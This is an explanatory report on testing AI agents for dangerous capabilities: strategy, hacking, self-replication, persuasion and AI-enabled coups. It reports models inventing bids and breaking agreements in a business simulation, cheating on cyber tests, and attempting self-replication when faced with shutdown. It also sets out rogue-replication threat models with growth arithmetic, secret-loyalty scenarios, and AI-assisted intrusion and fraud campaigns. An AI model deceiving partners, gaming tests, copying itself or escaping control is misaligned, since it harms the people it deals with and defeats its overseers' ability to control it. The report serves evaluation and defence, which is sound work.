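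Judgement seems to be a particular weakness. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. Faisal notes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, a year after every model had been clearly below it. There were few such tasks, so the results are a poor basis for predicting how fast this skill will improve.

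These results matter for strategy because software often cannot check whether a strategic decision was right. If the furniture agent chooses a new supplier, finding out whether the choice was good may take a year, and even then nobody will know how the other suppliers would have performed.

### Opponents who adapt

A software task stays the same while the agent works on it, but people respond to what the agent does. Suppose two firms sell the same bench, which costs $60 to make. Both charge $100 and split 100 customers a week, so each earns $2,000. If the furniture agent cuts its firm's price to $90 and wins every customer, the firm earns $3,000 that week. This plan works very well in a simulation where the other firm never changes its price.

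A real competitor would probably match the price. The firms would split the customers again, but each would earn only $1,500 a week, so two weeks of matched prices would wipe out the extra $1,000. A good strategist would predict this response before cutting the price. A test with a passive competitor can't distinguish that strategist from an agent that always undercuts.

Simulated businesses come closer to testing this skill. In the vending simulation described earlier, which included rival agents, Claude Opus 5's record balance works out at about $31 a day, including any money it started with. An assessor would need to know how a skilled person would do with the same machines and rivals to interpret that figure. Some of the model's success may have come from its invented bids and broken agreements, which would later hurt a real business. Dishonesty looks clever in a simulation if suppliers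 and competitors don't remember it, or if the year ends before they can retaliate.

Another limitation of competition among agents is that one of them comes first even if all are poor at strategy, so the businesses that survived in the *Claude Coke* economy weren't necessarily run by good strategists. Real shops like Luna's have human customers and suppliers, but a single shop with one manager leaves no other manager to compare with.

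An assessor could improve on these tests by running a negotiation or war game in which people play some of the roles. Skilled people should also take the agent's place, with the same information and budget, for comparison. The opponents should be able to study earlier games, because a trick that works at first may fail once they recognise it. The assessor should also penalise rule-breaking separately from the final score, or the test will have the same problem as GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon.

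Such a test needs many games. An agent exactly as good as its opponent has about a 25% chance of winning at least 12 games out of 20. Its chance of winning at least 120 out of 200 is only about 0.3%, so that result would be strong evidence of greater skill. But 200 long negotiations with expert human players would be slow and expensive, and the developer might replace the model before the assessor had finished.

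### Strategically superhuman agents

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on existential risk from AI agents, proposes watching for agents that are strategically superhuman, meaning better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The usual milestones, such as artificial general intelligence, don't identify which abilities would let an agent take control. An agent that can't solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand could still be extremely dangerous, because it could pay someone to do it.

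The relevant skills are those of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen. They include predicting how people and groups will behave, persuading them, building coalitions, and gathering resources over several years while adjusting the plan as circumstances change. According to the essay, existential risk from AI agents is likely to begin no earlier than when they match people in these skills, and probably soon afterwards. Anyone building a strategically superhuman agent would need to either give it goals compatible with human interests or understand its capabilities well enough to limit them.

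One reader objected that the standard would keep rising. People will use AI systems to improve their own strategies, so the best human groups will get stronger, and perhaps no agent will ever overtake them. The author accepted that this was possible but did not see it as the main hope, since agents could copy most of the methods people use, with possible exceptions such as devices that connect human brains to computers.

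Another reader pointed out that a small agent on a laptop, with little money, wouldn't defeat humanity even if nobody had limited it or given it good goals. The author replied that the definition already covers this, because strategic ability depends on circumstances. By that definition, the laptop agent counts as superhuman only if it has the resources to compete with the most capable human groups. The reader still doubted that good strategy would let an agent quickly dominate people who had AI tools of their own, but agreed that an agent with $10 billion "could do a fair bit of damage".

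The reply makes the definition more accurate but harder to test. An assessor can't measure strategic superiority in a simulation and apply the result everywhere, because the same agent might be harmless with an email account and formidable with a bank's money. It also isn't possible to run a fair contest between an agent and the best human groups, such as a government at war. The author admits that the concept is still vague.

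The claim about timing also seems too strong. Criminals with AI tools, or very large numbers of cooperating agents, could seriously endanger people before any agent matched the best human strategists.

For the furniture firm, a much lower standard is more useful, which is whether the agent can outmanoeuvre the people it will deal with. The agent might persuade a small workshop that depends on the firm for half its orders to accept a ruinous contract that a large manufacturer's lawyers would easily reject. The assessor could have people play the two suppliers, give both the same simulated offer, and see which notices the harmful terms.

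## Testing hacking, self-copying and the gaining of resources

The furniture agent's payment card has a limit, and the owner can switch the agent off. Neither protection would help much if the agent could break into other computers. It could then take money or computing power from strangers and run copies of itself on machines the owner doesn't know about.

Assessors look at hacking, self-copying and the gaining of resources together because each makes the others easier. An agent that steals a password may gain access to a bank account or a powerful computer, either of which can keep another copy running, and the new copy can look for more passwords. If an agent lacks one of these abilities, the others are much less dangerous. For example, somebody can stop a hacking agent that can't copy itself by unplugging its machine, and an agent that can copy itself will lose its hardware if it can't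 pay for it. Researchers use the term autonomous replication when an agent obtains computing power and runs further copies of itself without human help.

### Three kinds of hacking test

The simplest hacking test is a single challenge in which the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from a program or computer with a planted weakness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades its challenges by how much experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

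AISI also uses these challenges to estimate time horizons, at 80% reliability. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months up to February 2026, and then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did substantially better than that trend predicted. How much better is unclear because AISI, like METR, had too few long tasks. Only six of its challenges would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI had limited how much text the model could process.

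In a second kind of test, the agent must find a flaw in real software, build an exploit (a working attack that uses the flaw), or do both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* warns against treating the two skills as one, and the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 show why.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
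| Crash up-to-date open-source software without hints | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Progress towards a full attack on the code engine in Chrome | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Build a full working attack on the code engine in Firefox, starting from known crashes | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

Opus 4.8 is less than six percentage points behind Mythos 5 on the first task, but Mythos 5 succeeds ten times as often on the last. An assessor who tested only whether the models could find flaws would have concluded that they were about equally dangerous. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. This was one of the main reasons Anthropic decided to limit the model's release.

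The test behind the 88.4% supplied the crashes and left out the browser's outer layers of protection, so the figure isn't the chance of breaking into somebody's browser. Anthropic also ran these tests with its safeguards off. In Fable 5, the version for the general public, the safeguards redirect most hacking requests to Opus 4.8, so an ordinary customer gets roughly the performance shown in the first column of the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes it as the strongest at hacking of any model the company had released.

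A real attack combines many skills over hours or days. To test whether an agent can do this, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that the agent must work through machine by machine to reach a set goal. A range called The Last Ones has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10, and was also the first to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. In July, Claude Opus 5 finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, according to onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*.

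With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. The number of steps completed is more informative. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These networks are easy targets because nobody is defending them and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI has since built a range called Doing Life, with antivirus software on every machine and a few other basic protections. As of June, no model AISI had tested could finish it, though the best attempts reached step 21 of 23.

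A model that fails on an undefended network, given plenty of attempts and computing power, would very probably fail on a defended one. So the easy ranges are useful for ruling out a danger, but success on one is much weaker evidence of what would happen at a company with a competent security team. Successes also need checking, because AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

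Hacking ability also spreads quickly to open-weight models, whose weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. A full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of the three, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

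### Campaigns that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which its model Claude had carried out 80–90% of the work. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that people had to step in at only four to six decision points per campaign. If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many campaigns. The real gain is probably smaller, because these percentages measure operations rather than working hours, and choosing a target may take longer than carrying out a hundred routine steps.

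This way of working has since spread to much smaller groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted around fifty organisations. In one month, its agents identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment.

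Criminals linked to the group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and used it to reach the data of roughly 200 of its customers. The attackers then collected login data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, they went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A firm that checks its security alerts every morning could easily miss such an attack until it was over.

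In several of these cases, attackers used hacking to gain resources. They stole the keys that companies use to pay for AI services, then ran their own agents on the victims' accounts. Anthropic points out that a stolen key can be sold, supplies computing power at someone else's expense, and makes the thief's activity look like the victim's. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks, and the French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The furniture firm's AI account would be valuable to a thief for the same reasons, even if the firm had nothing else worth stealing.

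Anthropic chose the most notable cases, and it can only report people who used its services and got caught. The report is therefore good evidence of what is possible but gives little indication of how common such attacks are. None of the hacking cases involved the Fable or Mythos models, so the attackers were using weaker systems than those that scored highest in the tests.

The cases also don't show that an agent would do any of this alone. People picked the targets, reviewed what the agents had taken, and decided whom to extort. One Russian-speaking attacker demanded $1.5 million to $2.5 million for stolen data, but Anthropic doesn't report that anybody paid. An agent acting for itself would need to collect such a payment and turn it into computing power without human help, which is a separate skill from breaking in.

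### Copying itself

RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, splits autonomous replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on new hardware, and staying in operation. On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That is a fairly low standard, since an agent with a 7% chance of success per attempt would meet it. RepliBench also tested each part separately, so it didn't test whether an agent could do all four in a row.

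In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested hacking and self-copying in a single task. They told an agent to break into a server, copy a model onto it, and get the copy running. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4 over a similar period.

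Most of the improvement was in the routine work of moving and installing the model, rather than in hacking. Opus 4 had already taken full control of the server in all 36 of its runs, but it usually failed at that routine work. A developer who saw only the hacking score would have had no warning of the jump from 6% to 81%.

Air and colleagues had the Claude and GPT models copy an open-weight model instead of themselves, because those models' weights sit on their developers' servers. The open-weight models copied their own weights, and the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. If refusals count as failures, its rate falls to 27%, and GPT-5.4's falls from 33% to 15%.

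Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention. This shows that a chain of copies is possible, but not that it's reliable. In separate tests, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of first steps, 9% of second steps and 6% of third steps. With one attempt at each step, it would complete all three about once in a thousand tries.

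The targets were very weak. Each had one fairly simple flaw, no defences, and a password stored where the agent could find it. Air and colleagues also told the agent which machine to attack. They think the hardest step in the real world would be finding suitable servers, since few computers reachable from the internet have the processors a language model needs.

Guan and colleagues built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to the next, and used an open-weight model from 2025 to work out how to attack each machine. They tested it on a larger, isolated network of 33 machines. Over 15 seven-day runs, the worm took control of an average of 23.1 machines and installed a working copy on 20.4.

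About 44% of individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but about ten machines had still not been taken over after a week. If the attempts had been independent, three tries would have given an 82% chance of success, and a few retries would have been enough for almost any machine. But the copies all ran on the same model, so if one failed to take over a machine, the others were likely to fail too.

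This network was also undefended, with at least one planted flaw on every machine and no antivirus software or active firewalls. The researchers designed the worm to spread and gave it special tools for installing copies of itself. To save hardware, they ran the model centrally during the main experiments. In separate tests, the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts to set up the model on captured machines with a suitable processor. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have such a processor, so copies of the worm on the other 28 would depend on a model running elsewhere.

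In both studies the agent was following orders, but other studies give agents a reason to copy themselves without asking them to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has an agent keep an online service running under a changing load, and adds a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting parts of the service down. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study of this type in which more than half of the models tried to replicate. But adding copies of a service is a normal response to heavy traffic, so these attempts don't necessarily show that the models wanted to survive. In AISI's replication tests, the success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, with no spontaneous attempts.

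### When copies pay for more copies

An agent that can copy itself still has to keep the copies running. The simple arithmetic here uses invented figures to illustrate what this would take and which facts matter.

Suppose a copy earns $300 a day, costs $240 a day to run, and costs $1,800 to set up. Each copy has $60 left over every day, one thirtieth of the cost of setting up a new one. If the copies pool this money and spend all of it on new copies, their number grows by 3.3% a day and doubles in about 21 days. The first doubling takes longer, because a single copy needs 30 days to save $1,800.

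People or security software may also shut some copies down. The daily growth rate is then:

growth = (earnings − running cost) / setup cost − share of copies shut down each day

Growth stops if 3.3% of copies are shut down each day, because a copy then lasts 30 days on average, just long enough to pay for its replacement.

| Change to the example | Daily growth | Effect on the number of copies |
|---|---|---|
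| None | 3.3% | Doubles in 21 days |
| Earnings fall to $270 | 1.7% | Doubles in 42 days |
| Earnings fall to $240 | 0% | No growth |
| Half of all copies are lost within ten days | −3.4% | Halves in 20 days |
| Stolen hardware, so no running cost | 16.7% | Doubles in 4.5 days |
| Stolen hardware, and half of all copies are lost within ten days | 10% | Doubles in 7 days |

The population is very sensitive to small changes when profits are thin. A 10% fall in earnings halves the growth rate, and a 20% fall stops growth. Stealing hardware has a much larger effect than any other change, which is the main reason to test hacking and self-copying together.

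In 2024, METR described a threat model called rogue replication, in which AI agents gain resources, avoid shutdown, and become a population that nobody controls. The growth example follows the same steps and shows which parts of the scenario are open to doubt.

There may not be enough demand for what the copies sell. Growing at 3.3% a day, a single copy would become about 160,000 within a year, and together they would need to earn about $47 million a day. Long before then, they would be competing for the same customers with each other and with legitimate AI services that don't have to hide. Even $300 a day may be optimistic for the first copy, since Claude Opus 5 averaged at most about $31 a day in the vending simulation.

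Crime could pay better, since a single extortion payment of $1.5 million would be enough to set up more than 800 copies. But victims who lose that much call the police, and the copies would also compete with human criminals who use the same models. Income from crime would probably arrive in a few large, irregular payments, so a population that relied on it could grow quickly one month and run out of money the next.

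The second doubt is how quickly companies would detect the copies. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to notice an intrusion. If companies removed copies as soon as they noticed them, half would be gone within ten days, and a population that paid for its own hardware would shrink. But the last row of the table shows that the same rate wouldn't stop a population running on stolen hardware. Each copy in the Air study took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, so an agent could make many copies in ten days if there were enough weak machines to attack.

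The ten-day figure fits stolen machines better than rented ones. If an agent rents a server and pays on time, the hosting company has little reason to investigate. But the agent has to open accounts and make payments, and if the company discovers that the accounts are connected, it can close them all at once. Copies on rented servers might go unnoticed for longer but then disappear together, which a constant daily shutdown rate doesn't capture.

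The third doubt is about hardware, and how much each copy needs depends on the model. The smaller Qwen models in the Air study need one processor, which rents for $1–2 an hour, or at most $48 a day. The larger one needs two, at $120–192 a day. If each copy needed two processors, 160,000 copies would use less than 1% of the AI processors projected to exist worldwide at the end of 2026, so there would be enough for them. The copies would have more trouble getting access to that many processors without attracting attention.

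At least while open-weight models are months behind closed ones, the copies most able to make money are the hardest to make. To copy itself, a leading closed model would need more hardware and would first have to obtain its own weights, which developers guard closely. It could install an open-weight model instead, as Opus 4.6 did in the Air study, but its successors would be less capable and would probably earn less.

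These doubts make a self-supporting population of rogue agents look unlikely in the near future, though they don't rule it out. For now, a worm that people release on purpose seems the more pressing threat, because it doesn't have to earn anything if it runs on stolen machines, and its makers may be satisfied with a week of damage.

### Defenders with the same abilities

Defenders also need the skills that these tests measure. Finding a flaw lets them fix it, and working exploits help show which flaws are urgent. This is why Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners, who used it to secure important software before similar models became widely available.

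Suppose a program has 50 serious flaws, and a model can find 80% of them. If an attacker gets the model first, they can find 40 flaws to exploit. If the defenders get it first and fix what they find, only 10 flaws remain. An attacker using the same model will probably miss most of those too, because the defenders have already fixed the ones it is good at finding. An attacker with a better model may find all 10, so the defenders need to search again whenever a stronger model comes out.

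This advantage depends on people installing the fixes. In 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted Britain's National Health Service by exploiting a flaw, even though a fix had been available for months. AI shortens the time people have to install fixes. Guan and colleagues gave their worm public information about flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after its model's training had ended, and 41 of its 67 attempts to exploit them succeeded. A small company that updates its software once a quarter would be exposed for most of that quarter.

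AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which gives defenders a rough deadline. If a closed model can break into a certain kind of network today, an open-weight model without effective safeguards may be able to do so within about half a year. Large software companies can do a lot in that time. Hospitals, small manufacturers and owners of old equipment often can't, either because nobody is responsible for updates or because the maker no longer provides them. The same technology could therefore make well-run networks safer and neglected ones more dangerous.

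The worm that Guan and colleagues built also spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half of its small network, because the model had to reason about each target. Older worms, which repeat one prepared attack, can spread around the world in that time. Five days is long enough for defenders to notice and respond, though they will have less time as models become faster. Guan and colleagues also recommend dividing a network into separate parts, since their test network let every machine reach every other, which made spreading as easy as possible.

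The furniture firm can make its own agent a poor starting point for hacking or self-copying, though it can't do much about flaws in the rest of the world's software. The assessor should check that the server login doesn't reach the accounts or warehouse systems, that the shop's software updates itself, and that the firm's AI account has a daily spending limit. A sudden rise in that account's use would be one of the earliest signs that somebody, or the agent itself, was running copies the owner hadn't asked for.

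## Testing influence over people

If somebody gives the furniture agent the password to the accounts system, it doesn't need to break in. It has no machines of its own, but people can act for it. The owner can raise its card limit, the bank can release a payment, and the warehouse staff can load a van. Tricking people into giving up information or access is called social engineering. According to figures cited in *LLM agents security duality* (2026), it was the second most common pattern of data breach in 2025, at 17%.

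Influence also weakens any safeguard that depends on a person. The owner, who has to approve large price changes, reads the agent's emails and may come to agree with them. The bank's software, by contrast, enforces the card limit however well the agent argues.

### Argument, manipulation, fraud and trust

Suppose an agent is trying to get a login to an accounts system that one administrator controls. It could argue honestly that access would help it find unpaid invoices. It could manipulate the administrator by inventing a deadline and hinting at who will be blamed. It could commit fraud by sending a message that appears to come from the owner. It could also be helpful and friendly for three months before asking for the login.

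*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Rational persuasion relies on evidence that the person can examine and reject. This difference affects which defences work. Checking facts gives an administrator some protection against a bad argument, but catching a forged message requires checking the sender. Manipulation that exploits trust is harder to guard against, because people check less when they trust someone.

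### Experiments on political opinions

The largest experiments test whether models can persuade people through argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and then rated it again. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, roughly 40% of the effect remained.

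Models were most persuasive when they used facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Models told to use information were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. The instruction to use information also lowered the share of GPT-4o's claims rated accurate from 78% to 62%. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

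A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more.

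The advantage probably comes from volume. The AI systems replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The furniture firm could therefore limit how much its agent writes and how fast, though the agent might still be as persuasive as a very good debater.

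### From opinions to actions

An agent gains little by changing people's opinions unless they act on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI models asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

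Different strategies worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions, but the worst for getting signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. This is a problem for the firm, because an administrator who already wants to help colleagues can hand over a login without changing their mind about anything.

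The effect on donations was similar. In the study of human experts, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI system raised it by about 21 pence. But signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are easy decisions, and neither experiment shows that people would do something that could get them fired.

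### A developer's test of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. Some participants read cards that favoured one option. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. For some of these participants, the model was also instructed to manipulate them.

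In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear, when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. The second figure is the better guide to the model's propensity to manipulate, because nobody had told it to.

More manipulation by the model often made no detectable difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less success, perhaps because people noticed them, or because the model tried them on people who were already resisting. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where one version strengthened existing beliefs less often than the cards did. So a developer can't safely assume that the results of a political persuasion test also apply to money. An assessor can count manipulative phrases to see how the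 agent behaves, but needs a separate test of whether they influence people.

### Fraud and long relationships

The best field evidence comes from crime reports. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost across all complaints. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. The true AI-related total could be much higher because many victims don't realise that a scammer used AI, though some may suspect AI where there was none. The FBI didn't record AI separately in earlier years, so the report can't show a trend.

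Two of the smaller categories are closer to the administrator's situation. In business email fraud, a criminal typically poses as an executive and asks an employee to send money. Only 135 of these complaints mentioned AI, but the reported losses averaged about $224,000 each. The FBI also describes job applicants who seem to alter their voices in online interviews, generally to gain access to a company's network. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) mentions controlled experiments in which automated phone callers got people to reveal sensitive information.

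In some frauds, scammers spend weeks building a romance or friendship by text and then steer the victim towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day. None said that AI ran the whole scam. The operations still used people partly because trafficked workers were cheaper, and senior staff took over when it was time to get the money.

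The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could build that trust. For a week, 22 volunteers each exchanged messages with a person and an AI agent, believing that both were human. On the seventh day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the agent, compared with 18% for the human.

That is about ten people against four, so the real difference could be much smaller or larger. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and experienced scammers might have done better. The agent and the human partners also recommended different apps. Still, the volunteers sent the agent 70% to 80% of their messages, and several described it as a good listener. Agents have an advantage in this kind of work because they don't get bored or busy.

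### A population or one administrator

A small effect can be important in one setting and useless in another. Suppose a million people vote in a referendum, and an AI campaign moves one voter in a hundred from No to Yes. This changes the margin by 20,000 votes, enough to reverse any defeat of less than two percentage points. But an agent gains almost nothing from a one-percentage-point increase in the chance that a single administrator hands over a login.

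However, the agent needs only one person to agree, and it can ask several. Suppose 50 employees at a larger company have a useful login, and each has a 2% chance of giving it up when asked. If the agent asks them one at a time and nobody raises the alarm, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one login. Now suppose each employee also has a 5% chance of reporting the request, and the first report ends the attempt. The agent's chance falls to about 28%, because a report protects the employees it hasn't asked yet.

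The political experiments measure the first danger well but the second badly. They report an average shift, and a ten-point average could mean that everyone moved by ten points or that one person in ten moved by a hundred. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker who needs only one login. The petition and donation experiments measure the second danger better because they count actions. The app experiment comes closest, but it was tiny and the request was harmless. None of these experiments asked an employee to break a rule when their job was at stake and they could consult a colleague nearby.

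The assessor could run a more relevant test at the furniture firm. The staff would agree in advance to receive some staged requests over the next few months, without knowing when. The agent and a skilled person would each try to obtain a dummy login, and the assessor would record how many employees handed it over, checked with the owner first, or reported the request. A small firm would produce too few results for a precise estimate, but the firm might learn that nobody knows whom to tell about a suspicious request.

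### Does it work outside experiments?

Most of the large experiments paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

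The quiet persuasion moved views by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.49. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could easily be chance. Four in ten people in the quiet group never encountered the argument, but those who did moved by only about 0.09 points, so a lack of opportunities to present it doesn't fully explain the small effect. The quiet group also rated its chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

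There are other reasons to doubt that AI will control public opinion. In the study of human experts, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Voters also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, and those campaigns may be using the same models. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, so distrust of AI may protect voters less than people expect.

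One reply is that small effects add up, and Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Another is that AI systems will learn to tailor their arguments to each person, but the evidence for this is weak so far. In the 2025 experiments, giving models people's demographic details and explanations of their own views never increased persuasion by more than one point. None of these studies tested an agent with access to years of somebody's email, which would have far more information about that person.

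The argument that long relationships give an AI more influence is better supported for requests than for opinions. Eight weeks with a familiar chatbot hardly changed anyone's politics, whereas a week of friendly messages got several people to install an app. The fading of influence over time also protects less against requests, because a login that an administrator hands over on Friday still works on Monday, even if the administrator regrets sharing it.

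The results from the quiet chatbot are least reassuring about agents at work. The chatbot had to wait for people to mention jobs or money, but the furniture agent can start a conversation at any time, and an administrator expects requests for access. This evidence suggests that mass persuasion by stealth is difficult, but it is little help in judging whether the agent could obtain a login.

### How a small group could seize power

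Influence over people has always mattered to coup plotters, because soldiers and officials can refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace the people they depend on with AI systems loyal only to them. Somebody could also build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve a whole institution, or a few people could get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development. According to Forethought's summary of the report, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

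In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson describes three routes to a coup. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Persuasion matters most on the last route, because the leader still needs votes and cooperative officials. It matters less once machines can do the work of people who might refuse.

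Most of this doesn't require an AI agent with aims of its own.

| Part of the scenario | What the AI systems would do | Whose aim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Winning over voters and officials | Argue, bargain or deceive on instruction | The plotters' |
| Replacing people who might refuse | Obey orders | The plotters' |
| Planning the takeover | Choose the steps and adapt to resistance | The plotters' |
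| Holding a secret loyalty | Hide it, possibly for years, and act on it when the time comes | The person who planted it |
| Keeping power from the plotters | Disobey them | The agent's own |

Only the last row requires an agent with a goal its operators don't share. But an agent with a secret loyalty would behave much like one with its own hidden goal, so tests for one should help find the other. The plotters would also be taking a large risk. If they replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems that turned out to have other aims, fewer people would be left who could stop the systems.

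The scenario is about future systems, and the persuasion experiments provide little direct support for it. Persuading a general to betray the government is much harder than moving a stranger's opinion of a policy by ten points, especially when the general can talk to other generals. The plan would also need long-range strategic skill, which current tests measure poorly. But the main argument doesn't depend on extraordinary persuasion, because the plotters would have far fewer people to win over.

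Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A plotter would then have to corrupt more than one company, and staff at each one might notice and report it.

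## Testing AI research and weapons-related science

An agent's scores for hacking or persuasion describe one model at one time. If AI systems get better at AI research, stronger models will arrive sooner, and those scores will go out of date together. Skill in biology or chemistry does little for an agent's other abilities, but one successful attack with a biological or chemical weapon could do more harm than decades of fraud.

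If an assessor's results normally stay useful for a year, they will last about six months if developers start improving their models twice as fast. Weapons skills matter because the possible loss is so large. A 10% chance of losing $100,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion both have an expected cost of $10,000. If a new model raised the one-in-a-million chance to one in 100,000, the expected cost would rise tenfold, but probably no incident would reveal the change.

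The furniture agent has no reason to do AI research or weapons-related science. But its developer probably uses AI to build the model that the owner will install next year, and other customers using the same model may have laboratories.

### The parts of AI research

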